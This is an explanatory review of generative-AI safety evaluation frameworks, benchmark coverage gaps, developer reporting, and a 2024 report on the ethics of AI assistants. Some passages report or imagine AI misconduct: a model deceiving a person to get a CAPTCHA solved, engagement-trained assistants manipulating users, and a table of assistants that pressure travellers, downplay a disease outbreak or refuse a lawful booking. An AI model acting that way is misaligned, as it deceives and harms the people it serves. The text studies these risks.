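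Even with its bad items removed, StereoSet could still be unbalanced, because it covers some subjects much more heavily than others, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). Its overall score therefore partly reflects what the designers chose to sample, and a developer who improves a model only on the well-covered subjects may appear to have made it fairer in general.

Weidinger and colleagues recommended that evaluators base their definition of a harm on published research, expert knowledge or the views of varied groups of people, and document what the test leaves out. They also recommended comparing different tests of the same harm. If the results disagree, the tests are probably measuring different things.

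Other researchers think the problems start earlier, when evaluators define what they are measuring. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) used a different set of four steps, taken from earlier work: contextualise, systematise, operationalise and apply. To systematise a concept is to define it explicitly and break it into measurable parts before designing a test. Truong and colleagues argued that evaluators often skip this step, which makes their results less valid. *Position* (2025) makes a related case for a four-level framework based on measurement theory from the social sciences.

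This is a fair criticism of DeepMind's four steps, because an evaluator could follow them by choosing "stereotyping" as a target and collecting word pairs without first deciding what makes a stereotype harmful. But DeepMind's scheme has an explicit step for deciding whether a score is good enough, while the one Truong and colleagues used ends when the test produces a score. An evaluator could reasonably use both, defining the harm in detail at the start and setting a standard at the end.

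### Misinformation at each layer

In a case study on misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues divided the harm into narrower concepts and collected ways to measure each one.

Their examples of the harm include an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which circulated widely on Twitter in May 2023. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell.

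At the capability layer, evaluators can begin with factuality. For text, they can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or ask people to look for supporting sources. Checking is harder for pictures and video, which have few reference collections, and for subjects where knowledge is changing or people dispute the truth. Factuality is also a poor predictor of whether people will be misled. For example, few people would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, even though it is false.

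The framework therefore includes a second concept, credibility. Software can estimate how closely a generated picture resembles real ones, but its scores can correlate poorly with how people perceive quality. The third concept is societal relevance, since a convincing fake of police violence could do more damage just before an election than at another time. Journalists and professional fact-checkers could help set the criteria for relevance. A system that readily produces realistic pictures of explosions at government buildings would do badly on all three concepts, but evaluators would still not know whether anyone believes the pictures.

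At the human interaction layer, evaluators can test for deception by showing people real and synthetic material and asking which is which. To test for persuasion, they can ask people about their beliefs before and after exposure. Researchers had already run both kinds of study with AI-generated text.

Evaluators should also check whether people stop believing things that are true. Research on warnings about fake news found that labelling some items could make people more confident in the unlabelled ones. If synthetic pictures are labelled to keep people from being misled, but only half of them carry a label, the other half may become more convincing. A developer who tested only whether the labelling software worked would miss this effect.

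At the systemic impact layer, researchers can survey public trust in the media over time, or estimate how much false synthetic material people encounter. They can also compare areas with different levels of access to an AI system, as one group did when it studied activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. This helps to separate the effect of the system from changes that happen everywhere.

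Evidence about public trust is the hardest to use. Trust in the news might fall for many reasons, and even if researchers could show that synthetic media caused the decline, they could rarely tell whose model had produced the media. A developer deciding about one system would have a finding only about generative AI as a whole.

### Who should evaluate, and under what conditions?

Weidinger and colleagues assigned capability evaluation mainly to the developers of AI models, who know most about what they are building. Companies that turn models into applications should lead the evaluation of human interaction, because they choose the features and can see how customers behave. Third parties such as governments and civic groups are often best placed to evaluate systemic effects. They have specialist knowledge of areas such as finance or public health, and governments have a duty to protect the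 public over the long term.

These responsibilities are primary but not exclusive. Independent auditors may have good reasons to test capabilities, and public bodies may need to study how people interact with AI in high-stakes settings. Often the same company develops both the model and the application and is therefore responsible for both kinds of evaluation.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" sets four conditions for evaluation to have an effect. The tests must exist, which in 2023 they often did not, especially outside the capability layer. Organisations must run them regularly, from the planning of a system until after its release. The results must have consequences, so they have to reach decision-makers in time, and a company must be able to delay a release or suspend a system already in use. Evaluation must also become more standardised and independent.

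"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" takes its argument for starting early from safety engineering, where the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life. Early tests leave the most room to change a design but are less accurate, a trade-off known as the Collingridge dilemma. The paper therefore recommends evaluating at several points.

Frequent testing creates the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a developer runs the same 500 medical questions every week and adjusts the model whenever it gives a dangerous answer. After a few months the model may pass all 500 and still give dangerous answers to other questions. The test was useful for improving the model, but it no longer shows how safe the model is.

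Weidinger and colleagues wanted to keep assurance tests, which inform judgements about whether a system is safe, separate from the tests developers use to improve it. In their view, developers should not see the assurance tests or be able to work out what they contain, and other people should run them. An outside organisation could run them most credibly.

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind applied the idea. The company's "arm's-length" assurance evaluations used prompts that the development team could not see. This addresses training to the test, but it doesn't make the evaluators independent of the company. Google DeepMind also invited outside organisations to test the model.

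Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to find its flaws. In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues wanted researchers to publish and challenge evaluation methods, but warned that making the tests fully public could spoil them. One possible compromise is to let outsiders check a test through secure infrastructure that keeps its questions from developers.

### How Solaiman and colleagues divide the work

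A few months before DeepMind's framework appeared, a larger and more varied group published a different one, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023). The group began with workshops for thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, then invited thirty more researchers to develop the results at FAccT, the conference where DeepMind had presented its taxonomy a year earlier.

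"Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society" divides impacts into those that evaluators can assess in a "base system", which has no particular application yet, and those they can assess only among people and in society. The first group has seven categories: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of preparing data and moderating content. The second group has five: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Each category in the first group connects to at least one in the second.

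| Subject of evaluation | Weidinger and colleagues | Solaiman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in outputs | Capability | Base system |
| Energy used by a model | Capability | Base system |
| Harm to data annotators | Human interaction | Base system |
| Overreliance on outputs | Human interaction | People and society |
| Effects on employment | Systemic impact | People and society |

Both frameworks are based on the idea that tests without context give only limited information. They differ mainly in how they group harms. Solaiman and colleagues put an individual's overreliance on a chatbot and the public's declining trust in the media under the same heading. DeepMind's framework separates them, which is useful because researchers can detect overreliance in a laboratory experiment but need data on a whole population to detect a change in public trust.

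The base-system list, by contrast, suits a developer who is about to release a general-purpose model and doesn't know how people will use it. It also covers costs that users never see, such as what a company pays for computing power. Solaiman and colleagues recommended giving all their categories equal importance and included possible remedies for effects on people and society. But their advice on measuring those effects is less detailed, and they acknowledged that few case studies existed.

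### Does anyone own the systemic layer?

If governments, regulators and civic groups share responsibility for systemic effects, each can leave the work to the others. Weidinger and Isaac replied that no layer belongs entirely to one actor, and that the main responsibility depends on who is best placed to do the work. But being well placed to do the work doesn't oblige anyone to do it. A regulator may be well placed to study the effects of chatbots on public trust and still have no budget or legal duty to do so.

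In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues gave third parties the main responsibility for evaluating systemic effects, but these groups may lack the data they need unless companies share it. The paper noted that application developers may have exclusive access to records of how people use a system, which puts developers in a key position to study those effects.

Later evidence suggests this is a serious problem. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, along with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each on how much detail it gave about seven kinds of social impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a well-documented one. Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64.

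The size of that gap partly reflects the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations, whereas a developer's report counted even if it contained none. The scores also measure detail rather than quality. The study is more informative about access. Outsiders did thorough work on bias and harmful content, which they can study by using a model. They could do much less on environmental impact or the treatment of data workers, because the developers hold the necessary information. Only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned data and moderation labour.

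Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people at organisations that develop models. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help a product's adoption, affect business results or are legally required. If so, the shared responsibility that DeepMind's researchers described will not produce much systemic evaluation unless someone requires it or pays for it.

The study does not test the systemic layer directly. It uses the seven base-system categories from Solaiman and colleagues and leaves out effects on people and society, because those depend on how people deploy a model. But evaluating the systemic layer requires even more information from companies than the outsiders in this study needed, so evaluators are likely to meet the same obstacle there.

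Weidinger has since put more emphasis on institutions. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues drew lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. They argued that the field must establish evaluation institutions and norms, as well as metrics that reflect real-world performance and improve over time.

### Does the evidence arrive in time?

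The 2023 paper concedes much of the objection about timing. It says that evidence from assessments after release comes too late to guide a model's development or prevent real harm, and that society may by then be locked into a harmful technology. But it argues that evaluators need not wait for release, because they can run forecasts, study comparable technologies, or try the system in one organisation first.

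Those methods can show that a risk deserves attention, but their weaknesses matter most when a company is deciding whether to release a system. A forecast that a model overlaps with half of an accountant's tasks can't be used to predict whether accountants will earn more or lose their jobs in large numbers. A pilot gives better evidence about one workplace, but can't show what happens when every firm adopts the system.

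The paper also points out that developers can update software after release, at some cost, which makes evidence found at that stage more useful than it would be for a bridge or a dam. This applies much less to a model that people have downloaded than to a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, since the developer can't recall the copies. Withdrawing a system can also do harm, as the Reddit posts from people grieving for discontinued AI companions suggest.

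Because of the timing problem, developers tend to fall back on the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind's evaluations focused on early indicators of harm, such as a model's outputs. That is reasonable for decisions made before release, but an early indicator is useful only if someone later checks whether it predicted the harm.

### Can evaluators combine the results?

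Weidinger and colleagues wrote that integrating the results from all three layers gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they gave no procedure for doing this. Their misinformation case study collects methods and findings from many separate projects, rather than evaluating one system at all three layers and reaching an overall judgment.

Evaluators can sometimes combine results from two layers by multiplying them. Suppose 2% of chatbot A's answers are false and its users believe 60% of the false ones, while 10% of chatbot B's answers are false and its users believe 10% of those. Then 1.2% of A's answers create a false belief, compared with 1% of B's. A misleads people slightly more often, although it makes a fifth as many errors. The calculation is valid only if the false answers in the user study resemble those people receive in ordinary use.

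A national survey that finds declining trust in newspapers can't be included similarly, because it uses a different unit, covers people who have never used either chatbot, and can't show how much of the decline is due to A or B.

The 2023 paper gives a partial answer. It warns that merging many tests into one score can hide failures, such as poor performance for a particular group. It also says that the acceptable level of risk depends on the application and that legitimate institutions should decide it. On this view, evaluators should present the results side by side and let people with the authority to decide weigh them.

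That is a good reason not to publish a single safety score, but a company still needs a rule for conflicting results. If a model passes its capability tests but a pilot finds that users are being harmed, the paper's reasoning implies that the pilot should count for more, because capability is only a proxy. The paper doesn't state this explicitly, or specify how strong the evidence from a pilot must be to stop a release.

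## Do the evaluations that the framework calls for exist?

In 2023, most of the evaluations that the framework calls for did not exist. When Weidinger and colleagues proposed the three-layer framework, they also surveyed existing safety evaluations of generative AI systems. According to Weidinger and Isaac's summary, 85.6% of those evaluations belonged to the capability layer, 9.1% to the human interaction layer and 5.3% to the systemic impact layer.

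### How the 2023 survey worked

The researchers and their reviewers listed every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. An academic paper or online report qualified if it contained an evaluation and gave results for a generative AI system. The evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, such as 500 questions and an error rate, or a method such as red teaming or an experiment with users. The researchers classified each evaluation by layer, risk area and type of output (text, images, audio, video or a combination). They published the list as a repository for other evaluators.

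Weidinger and colleagues found three gaps. One is the context gap, a shortage of evaluations outside the capability layer. They thought it arose partly because developers mostly reported capability tests when they announced large new models.

The coverage gap, a shortage of evaluations for particular risks, was worst for information and safety, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Even the better-covered risks had narrow tests. The researchers found 83 evaluations of representation harms, but 60 covered only text, and 17% measured associations between occupations and two genders. Several tests of "discriminatory bias" considered only binary gender or skin colour, leaving out disability, age, religion, nationality and social class.

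The multimodal gap is the shortage of evaluations for outputs other than text. About three quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio, and the researchers found none for video. Systems that produced convincing speech and music already existed. Speech recognition software was known to handle some dialects worse than others, and systems that generate speech might do the same, but evaluators had no tool to check.

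Combined outputs, such as a picture with a caption, are even harder to evaluate. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk, but beside a picture of a group of people it may be harassment. An evaluator who tested the caption and the picture separately would find nothing wrong with either.

### The peer-reviewed version

A year later the group published a more systematic review of more than 200 evaluations, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched academic databases and the websites of AI policy organisations, read the documentation of major models, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form.

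| | 2023 survey | 2024 review |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 10 October 2023 | 15 December 2023 |
| Main source | Evaluations known to authors and reviewers | Systematic search |
| Evaluations of representation harms | 83 | 95, including toxicity |
| Share of these on gender and occupation | 17% | 23% |
| Thinnest risk areas | Information and safety; autonomy and integrity; socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use; autonomy and integrity; socioeconomic and environmental |
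| Evaluations of audio and video | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

The cut-off dates are only about two months apart, so the differences probably come from the search and the coding rather than changes in the field. A wider search found the same three gaps, which is reassuring.

The figures for the outer layers are less certain. In their 2025 paper on evaluation science, Weidinger and colleagues cited the 2024 review as finding that less than 6% of evaluations accounted for human–AI interaction and less than 10% for broader context. In the 2023 figures, human interaction had the larger share. Either the 2024 review found the opposite order or someone swapped the two numbers. Either way, roughly 85% of the evaluations were at the capability layer.

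### What such a count can and can't show

The most useful results are the zeros, the risks for which the search found no tests. Rauh and colleagues pointed out that the number of tests doesn't show how well they cover a risk, but if a broad search finds none, a developer has no ready-made test to use. Even the zeros depend on the rules for which tests to count. The researchers knew of tests for hate speech and extremism in videos, but excluded them because nobody had applied them to a generative system.

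The percentages are harder to interpret because they reflect the number of evaluations published, which is a poor guide to how much researchers learned. Suppose ten teams each publish a slightly different test of gender stereotypes, and another team publishes a two-year study of people who use AI companions. The survey would count ten capability evaluations and one human interaction evaluation, although the long study might reveal more about harm than the ten tests together.

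The counts also depend on how the evaluations were found. The 2023 survey relied on the knowledge of people at one AI company and their reviewers, who were likely to know machine-learning benchmarks better than field studies by labour economists. The 2024 search reduced this problem but covered only publications in English. Neither review could include tests that developers kept private, so the counts may understate the attention that companies gave the outer layers. Rauh and colleagues also did not check the quality of the evaluations they included, and warned readers not to treat inclusion as an endorsement.

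### Can evaluators fill the gaps cheaply?

Both papers suggested some quick ways to extend existing tests. One is to reuse a test for a new purpose, which developers already did. Winogender and Winobias, for example, test whether a language model can work out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers adopted them as general tests of bias because they measure associations between gender and occupation. Researchers then built tests for image generators around the same association. A measure that suited one narrow problem in language processing became a standard measure of social bias, which helps explain why so many of the tests in the repository are similar.

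Evaluators can also convert other outputs into text, for instance by transcribing speech or captioning pictures, and then run text tests on the result. But this loses information, since a transcript omits a sarcastic tone and doesn't show that a system has imitated a real person's voice without permission. The conversion may also add errors. If captioning software tends to describe anyone on a motorcycle as a man, an evaluator who reads only the captions will misjudge the bias in the pictures.

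A third option is to have AI models write prompts that provoke harmful answers and then classify the results. This is faster than hiring people and spares them from reading disturbing material. But a model may miss the same problems as the system it tests, especially if both come from the same model family.

These methods mainly help at the capability layer. For the outer layers, Rauh and colleagues recommended borrowing established methods from other disciplines, such as long-term studies of users, ethnography and assessments of economic impact. For a general-purpose model with no settled use, evaluators could start with hypothetical high-risk applications and map the steps a user would take in each. This requires no new science, but companies would have to hire or fund people from outside machine learning.

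### Lessons from medicine and cars

In March 2025, Weidinger and co-authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, Hugging Face and several American universities argued for a more basic change. They wanted evaluation to become a science, with testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, and findings that hold in new situations. They drew three lessons from industries with longer experience of safety testing.

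The first is that metrics must reflect real-world performance. Drug companies test a medicine in stages before selling it, but some side effects appear only when many people take it, so regulators also collect reports after approval. Such reports helped American authorities discover that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle. They issued a warning and adjusted their dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

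The second lesson is that evaluators must keep revising what they measure and how. The car industry initially blamed accidents on drivers, which led to driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. When accidents kept increasing, attention moved to seat belts and to a car's "crashworthiness", for which the manufacturer was responsible. In Europe the concept later expanded to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. AI evaluators could similarly learn from how people use AI systems. If monitoring shows that AI-written code runs correctly but users often misunderstand it, they can add a readability test.

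The third lesson is that evaluation needs institutions. A 1966 law in the United States led to a national traffic safety agency, whose monitoring had prompted recalls of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. The agency's own later estimate was that 613,501 lives had been saved between 1960 and 2012, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Ralph Nader, who had campaigned for the law, gave much of the credit to the enforcement of government standards, which included regular measurement. The example is therefore better evidence for testing backed by legal powers than for testing alone.

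The 2025 paper acknowledges that the comparison with AI has limits. A crash test measures how a car performs in a defined event, but a chatbot has no fixed set of uses, may answer the same question differently each time, and may affect a person gradually over months of conversation.

Better evaluation will also cost more. In 2022, running HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for the open ones. Older benchmarks could run on a laptop in a few hours. HELM tests only models, and long studies of people would add to the cost.

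Independent evaluators have since gained some access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish the report without needing their approval. This arrangement is closer to the institutions proposed in the 2025 paper, but METR depended on the companies' cooperation, while the traffic agency was backed by law.

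### Do developers report the tests that exist?

Even when a test exists, developers have to run it for it to protect anyone, and publish the results for outsiders to judge them. A November 2025 study by Reuel and colleagues, which later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined whether developers do this. It found that their release reports gave far less detail about social impacts than third-party evaluations did.

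The results by category show where outsiders could make up for what developers did not report. Each entry in the table is one source's evaluation of one model, so a study that tested several models produced several entries.

| Kind of impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
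| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most attention overall, but half the developers' reports contained nothing on it. One interviewee explained that companies worry about toxic output because it can damage their reputation, and that bias and unequal performance matter less to their reputation.

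Reporting has also become less detailed in some areas. On the study's scale from 0 to 3, reporting on environmental impact averaged 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. The quarterly samples are small and include different companies, so comparisons within a single company are more informative. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for OPT and the first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

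A lack of methods can't explain these declines, since the companies had reported the same things before. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid so they don't look bad. Another said that their organisation played down bias because of the political climate. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, but they fit the pattern in the reports. The 2023 survey attributed the gaps mainly to a shortage of tools, but for environmental impact, at least, the main problem is now that companies are unwilling to report it.

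The same research coalition followed this with a tool for tracking published results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length or the setting that controls how random the model's choices are.

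For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Safety benchmarks did better than others in one respect, because developers were the only source for 0.8% of them, compared with 15.1% of tests of AI agents. The collection consists of benchmark results, so it shows how hard it is to trust the evidence at the capability layer but does not cover the two outer layers.

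### Has the gap narrowed?

Evaluators now have many more tests to choose from at the capability layer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, about as many as the evaluations of all kinds in the 2024 review. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identified 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Few of these could have been in DeepMind's repository, which closed in 2023.

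The number of tests has grown, but their scope has not broadened much. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 benchmarks tested only for risks that their designers had defined in advance, and that only two uncovered risks nobody had foreseen. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those justified the distinction with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

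Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues proposed a simple correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. In tests, the model refused 95.1% of harmful requests involving hate and 84.8% of those involving sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, hate made up 0.14% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. The formula gives about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hate and about 900 for sexual content, roughly 130 times as many, though the refusal rates differ by only about 10 percentage points. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. The estimate is crude, because real users may phrase their requests differently from the test. Still, a little information about use changes which problem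 looks more urgent, as the three-layer framework would predict.

The human interaction layer shows less sign of progress. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that evaluators often reduce a long conversation to a single score for correctness or preference, which hides problems that develop over several exchanges. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports that evaluators still often test models separately from the products and workflows that contain them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to web search changes a model's output, so a test of the model alone may not describe the product people use. These papers document a continuing problem but don't measure its size.

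The evidence is weakest for the systemic layer. The 2025 study deliberately excluded effects on people and society, and the 2026 reviews cover benchmarks. None of them sorts evaluations into the three layers, so they offer no newer figures to compare with the 9.1% and 5.3% from 2023. Microsoft, like Google DeepMind, accepts that harm depends on context, according to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025).

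The gap has therefore narrowed only in the range of capability tests, and mostly for text and agents. A company can now choose from dozens of published benchmarks to test whether its agent will obey a malicious instruction, but it will probably have to commission its own research to learn how the agent affects users' judgement over a year, or employment in the firms that adopt it.

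## What does the 2024 report say about the ethics of AI assistants?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) tries to anticipate the effects of AI assistants, since nobody can study how a product affects its users before the product exists.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls its method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It uses evidence about existing products, such as voice assistants, social robots and recommender systems, to reason about more capable ones. The report says it probably misses some risks, partly because subject experts wrote most of the text. It recommends that other researchers test what it calls its empirical conjectures by running experiments and consulting a wider range of people.

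### What counts as an advanced AI assistant?

The report defines an assistant as an agent that acts for a user, communicates in natural language and keeps to the user's expectations. Each of these features has ethical consequences.

An agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, without a person directing each step. An assistant asked to book a restaurant, for example, may check the user's calendar, ask what food she likes, search the web and fill in the restaurant's form, whereas a calculator always works the same way. The assistant's freedom to choose its method makes it useful but also allows it to choose a harmful one. Gabriel and colleagues did not claim that such a system has beliefs or desires.

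The natural-language interface lets people without technical training use the system, but it also encourages them to treat it as a social partner. Because the assistant acts for a user, it may decide how to reach the user's goals but should not set goals of its own. It may also work in several domains, so the same program could be both a tutor and a confidant, and rules that suit one role may not suit the other.

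Keeping to a user's expectations restricts an assistant more than following her instructions does. Suppose a user in London asks for the cheapest flight to Rome, and the assistant books one that leaves from Manchester at six in the morning. The assistant has followed her instruction, but she wouldn't have expected that flight, so it should have checked with her before booking.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines assistants by what their developers intend them to do, not by how well they do it or whether they benefit anyone. An assistant that emails the wrong person or manipulates its user therefore still counts as an assistant, and the same ethical standards apply to it.

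### Who should an assistant be aligned with?

Earlier work on alignment usually considered one AI system and one person or group. Gabriel and colleagues described a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who never use the technology. They counted the assistant as a party because it may pursue a goal that suits nobody else, though they assumed that it has no moral standing.

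The report defines an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. It lists eight forms of misalignment, and the table applies them to an assistant that books a trip. The example of hotels paying for preference comes from the report, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Form of misalignment | What might happen when an assistant books a trip |
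|---|---|
| Favours the assistant over the user | Its training rewarded completed bookings, so it pressures a hesitant traveller into paying |
| Favours the assistant over society | To complete the booking, it plays down an outbreak of disease, and the traveller spreads the infection |
| Favours the user over society | It reserves seats on ten flights so that she can decide later, and other people can't book them |
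| Favours the developer over the user | It recommends hotels that pay the developer, although others would suit her better |
| Favours the developer over society | The developer skips security tests to save money, and criminals use the assistant to make fraudulent bookings |
| Favours society over the user | It refuses to book a lawful trip because of an excessively broad national security rule |
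| Harms the user and benefits nobody | It confuses two dates and leaves her stranded |
| Harms society and benefits nobody | It works badly for disabled travellers, and nobody gains from the fault |

A single booking can involve several of these conflicts. Suppose the traveller wants a quiet hotel near a conference, and the assistant sends her to one that pays the developer and costs £40 a night more than a better one nearby. The developer gains at her expense. If millions of people use the same assistant, small hotels that can't afford to pay may close, and the developer then also gains at society's expense. A law that banned all personal recommendations would protect the small hotels, but it might do so at the traveller's expense by depriving her of useful advice.

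An assistant could also favour the user over the developer, for instance through strong privacy protections that deprive the company of valuable data. Gabriel and colleagues thought this might be a commercial problem but not necessarily an ethical one.

The account depends heavily on the word "disproportionately". It identifies who might lose from a booking, but it can't show whether reserving two flights is acceptable and reserving ten is not. The report says society should settle such questions through fair deliberation, within limits set by people's rights. It also acknowledges that developers often made decisions about training principles that outsiders could not see. Until a public process produces better principles, the developer, one of the four parties, largely decides what counts as a fair balance.

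The four-party account improves on an earlier framework from Amanda Askell and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and colleagues thought these qualities had worked well for chatbots but did not settle conflicts between people. For example, if a user asks which hotel a colleague has booked, an honest answer may violate the colleague's privacy. In such a case, they preferred to ask what rights the colleague has rather than add up the benefits and harms to both people.

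### Short-term wishes and long-term well-being

Developers often infer what users want from their clicks, choices and ratings. Gabriel and colleagues argued that these signals are a poor guide to what is good for people. Someone may choose something because of false information, or because they have adapted to having nothing better, and a company can still profit from the choice. An assistant that learns from such choices may please users in the moment but neglect their longer-term interests.

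*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* took recommender systems, which tend to optimise for immediate reactions, as its main precedent. It cited mixed evidence on whether digital technology harms people. Some research linked more screen time to loneliness, for instance, while some personalised mindfulness programmes had shown promise.

It is also hard to say what an assistant should aim for instead. Suppose a retired man asks his assistant for another crossword every evening and ignores its suggestion of a walking group. If well-being consists of pleasure, the crosswords may be enough. If it consists of getting what one wants, someone has to decide whether to count his present wishes or the ones he would have after careful thought. If friendship and health are good for people regardless of what they want, the assistant has a reason to keep suggesting the walking group.

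Philosophers have defended all three views, and "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" does not choose between them. It asks developers to be transparent about which view a product relies on. It also leaves open whether assistants should improve well-being or only avoid reducing it.

Choosing what to measure is also difficult. One study found that illness near the end of life explained only 20% of the variation in how people rated their own well-being. In another, people who used a deliberately worsened search engine succeeded as often as people who used the original, because they changed how they searched. A developer who tracked only the success rate would not have noticed that the product had become worse. The argument against relying on clicks is therefore convincing, but it gives developers much less help in choosing a replacement.

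### Manipulation

Rational persuasion influences people by giving them reasons. Gabriel and colleagues contrasted it with manipulation, which typically bypasses a person's reasoning, and deception, which aims to create a false belief. Coercion leaves someone with no acceptable alternative, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of their circumstances. An online casino would exploit gambling addicts if it used AI to identify them and offered them a free bet whenever they seemed about to leave.

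An assistant could manipulate people without anyone intending it to. Suppose a company trains a fitness assistant to keep users engaged. The assistant may learn to leave out the risks of excessive exercise, or to exploit users' worries about their looks, because both keep people exercising. Some users might injure themselves as a result.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* predicts that conversation will increase this risk because it allows flattery, guilt-tripping and emotional pressure. An assistant may also have a lot of information about its user, and people tend to overestimate a fluent machine's knowledge.

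The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. In one experiment, language models changed people's views on assault weapons, green energy and paid parental leave, but they may have done so by offering good reasons. Evidence of deception came from a test that OpenAI described in 2023. A model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot and should invent an excuse, and the person solved the puzzle. This single staged episode shows that a model could deceive someone, but not how often assistants would do so in ordinary use.

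Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. Michael Klenk, who co-wrote the report, argued in 2022 that it does not have to be hidden. In response, the report treats secrecy as a common but not necessary feature of manipulation. If manipulation can be open, telling users that an assistant is trying to influence them will not be enough to prevent it, because guilt-tripping, for example, can work on people who recognise it.

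Gabriel and colleagues suggested that developers could limit how much an assistant remembers, discourage phrases such as "I feel", show the sources of its claims, and restrict flattery and bullying. They accepted that these safeguards have drawbacks, since an assistant that forgets its user's preferences is less useful. Context also matters, because people expect a shop to advertise to them, but the same sales pitch may be wrong if it comes from an assistant they regard as a friend or therapist.

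### Human-like assistants and attachment

People attribute human traits to machines largely without meaning to. In experiments published in 1994, participants were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they knew they were machines. Assistants give people many more reasons to respond this way. Developers add some deliberately, such as a name or a realistic voice, and others come from training data written by humans. One analysis found that about a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used datasets contained statements that would make a machine sound human, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

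Gabriel and colleagues argued that these features lead to harm mainly through trust and emotional attachment. A user who feels close to an assistant may tell it secrets, let it make decisions for her, or rely on it in a crisis that needs a professional. She may feel betrayed when it behaves strangely. She may also feel guilty about neglecting its supposed needs and take time from her own life to meet them.

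Some of this had already happened. In early 2023 the company Luka changed its Replika companions to respond less intimately, and users said they were heartbroken. But much of the supporting research concerned robots and voice assistants, which may affect people differently. The report also described more distant possibilities, such as people withdrawing from human relationships or losing interest in views they do not share. It called these risks hypothetical and said that they could not guide development on their own.

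In July 2024 Gabriel told Hendrix that many Replika users had formed profound bonds with their companions, and that preliminary evidence did not necessarily show that these bonds harmed them. He emphasized harm less than the report did, but he did not contradict it, because the report says that seeing an assistant as human-like is unlikely to cause harm by itself.

The later grief over GPT-4o in the Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues seems to support the forecast about sudden changes. OpenAI had offered GPT-4o as a general-purpose model, so this kind of attachment was not limited to products sold as companions.

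### Is it paternalistic to protect people from attachment?

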